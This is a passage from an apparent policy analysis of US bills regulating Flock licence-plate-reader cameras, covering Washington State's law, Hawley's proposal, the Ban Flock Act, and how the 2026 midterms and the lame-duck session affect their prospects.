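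Washington State regulates the cameras strictly. Stop Flock's *Washington Adds Safeguards for Flock Cameras with Driver Privacy Act* summarises its law, which passed with strong support from both parties. Police may use the cameras only for felonies and gross misdemeanours, the more serious of the state's two classes of misdemeanour. They may not put cameras near schools or healthcare facilities, or use them for immigration enforcement. They must delete the data after 21 days. Breaking the law is a gross misdemeanour.

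Hawley's bill would require data to be deleted after ten days, a stricter limit than the 21 days in Washington state's law. In most other ways the state law is tougher, because it limits what police may search for and exposes them to prosecution. A federal bill that combined the state's search limits and penalties with Hawley's deletion period would have dealt with two of the three cases much better than his bill alone, by forbidding the immigration search and making the stalking a crime.

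None of the six bills appears to offer an option between a ban and ordinary regulation, in which a camera would check each plate against a list of wanted cars and immediately delete the record if it didn't match. Police would still be alerted to stolen cars and abducted children, but they could no longer look up where somebody had been, which is what worries nearly all the critics. The ACLU's analyst accepted in 2022 that such a camera would pose little risk if the list was sound. Hit-and-run investigations would suffer, but the 48-hour limit in the Ban Flock Act might be a reasonable compromise, because it would give investigators two days to request the data.

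The allies therefore disagree on two points. The ACLU and the Senate progressives think the main harm is collecting the data, while the Institute for Justice and most of the Republicans think it is searching the data without supervision. Those who would keep the cameras also disagree about who should approve a search. Hawley would apparently trust a police supervisor, while the Institute for Justice's model bill requires a judge. The second disagreement looks easier to resolve. Hawley could add a warrant requirement for older records without giving up anything else in his bill, and his votes on Section 702 suggest that he has no objection in principle.

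### The end of this Congress and the start of the next

None of the six bills is known to have had a committee vote by early December 2026. PolicySoup's *Flock-Off Act* page listed the bill's referral to the House Oversight Committee and nothing after that. The other House bills had made no reported progress.

Hawley may not have formally introduced his bill yet. Several outlets reported that he introduced it on 30 September, but his announcement that day, as reproduced by Targeted News Service, said he "will introduce" it. Hardin also used the future tense on 4 October. Senators had left Washington on the night of the announcement and were not due back until 9 November, according to News From The States' *US Senate leaves nation's capital in advance of midterms* (2026). No bill number or cosponsor has become public since. The Ban Flock Act, which its sponsors released two days after the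 Senate left, also has no publicly reported number.

The bills had little time left. Hagen (2026) reported in *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame duck* that, as of 25 November, Congress had three weeks to get through a long list of business, with funding the government at the top. Bills that have not become law expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one. A plate-reader amendment to a larger bill could move faster, but nobody is known to have proposed one for the December session.

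The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of Congress from January, according to News From The States' *GOP Congress faces funding deadline, farm bill, lengthy to-do list* (2026). The majority party chairs every committee and subcommittee, so Hawley will lose his chairmanship. He will no longer be able to call a hearing on Flock, choose most of the witnesses or begin a subpoena. Durbin, the Democrat who might have taken over, did not run for re-election.

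Hawley can still write letters, question witnesses and sponsor bills. A new Democratic chair who cared about plate readers could work with him, as Richard Blumenthal did on AI in 2023. But the chair would decide whether the subject got any time, and could start from the Ban Flock Act instead of Hawley's bill.

The change may matter more in the House. Robert Garcia, who helped open the House inquiry into Flock in 2025, is in line to chair the Oversight Committee. As chairman he could subpoena the company, which he could not do then, and Flock would have to produce the search logs that Hawley never requested.

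Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and Democrats will have fewer. Few Republicans are likely to vote for a bill that takes housing and transport money from towns with cameras. A bill limited to federal agencies would have better prospects, since Burchett and Sanders have already proposed much the same rules. Hawley's approach might too, if it also required a warrant. The elections have reduced Hawley's power over the agenda, but he remains as useful a partner as before because he is one of only two Republican senators who have publicly asked for tighter controls.

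President Trump has said he likes the cameras and could veto a bill, in which case both chambers would need two-thirds majorities to override him. Congress might avoid a veto by putting a funding restriction into one of the large annual spending bills, because a president can't reject the restriction without also rejecting the bill's other funding. Merkley, a sponsor of the Ban Flock Act, sits on the Senate committee that writes those bills.
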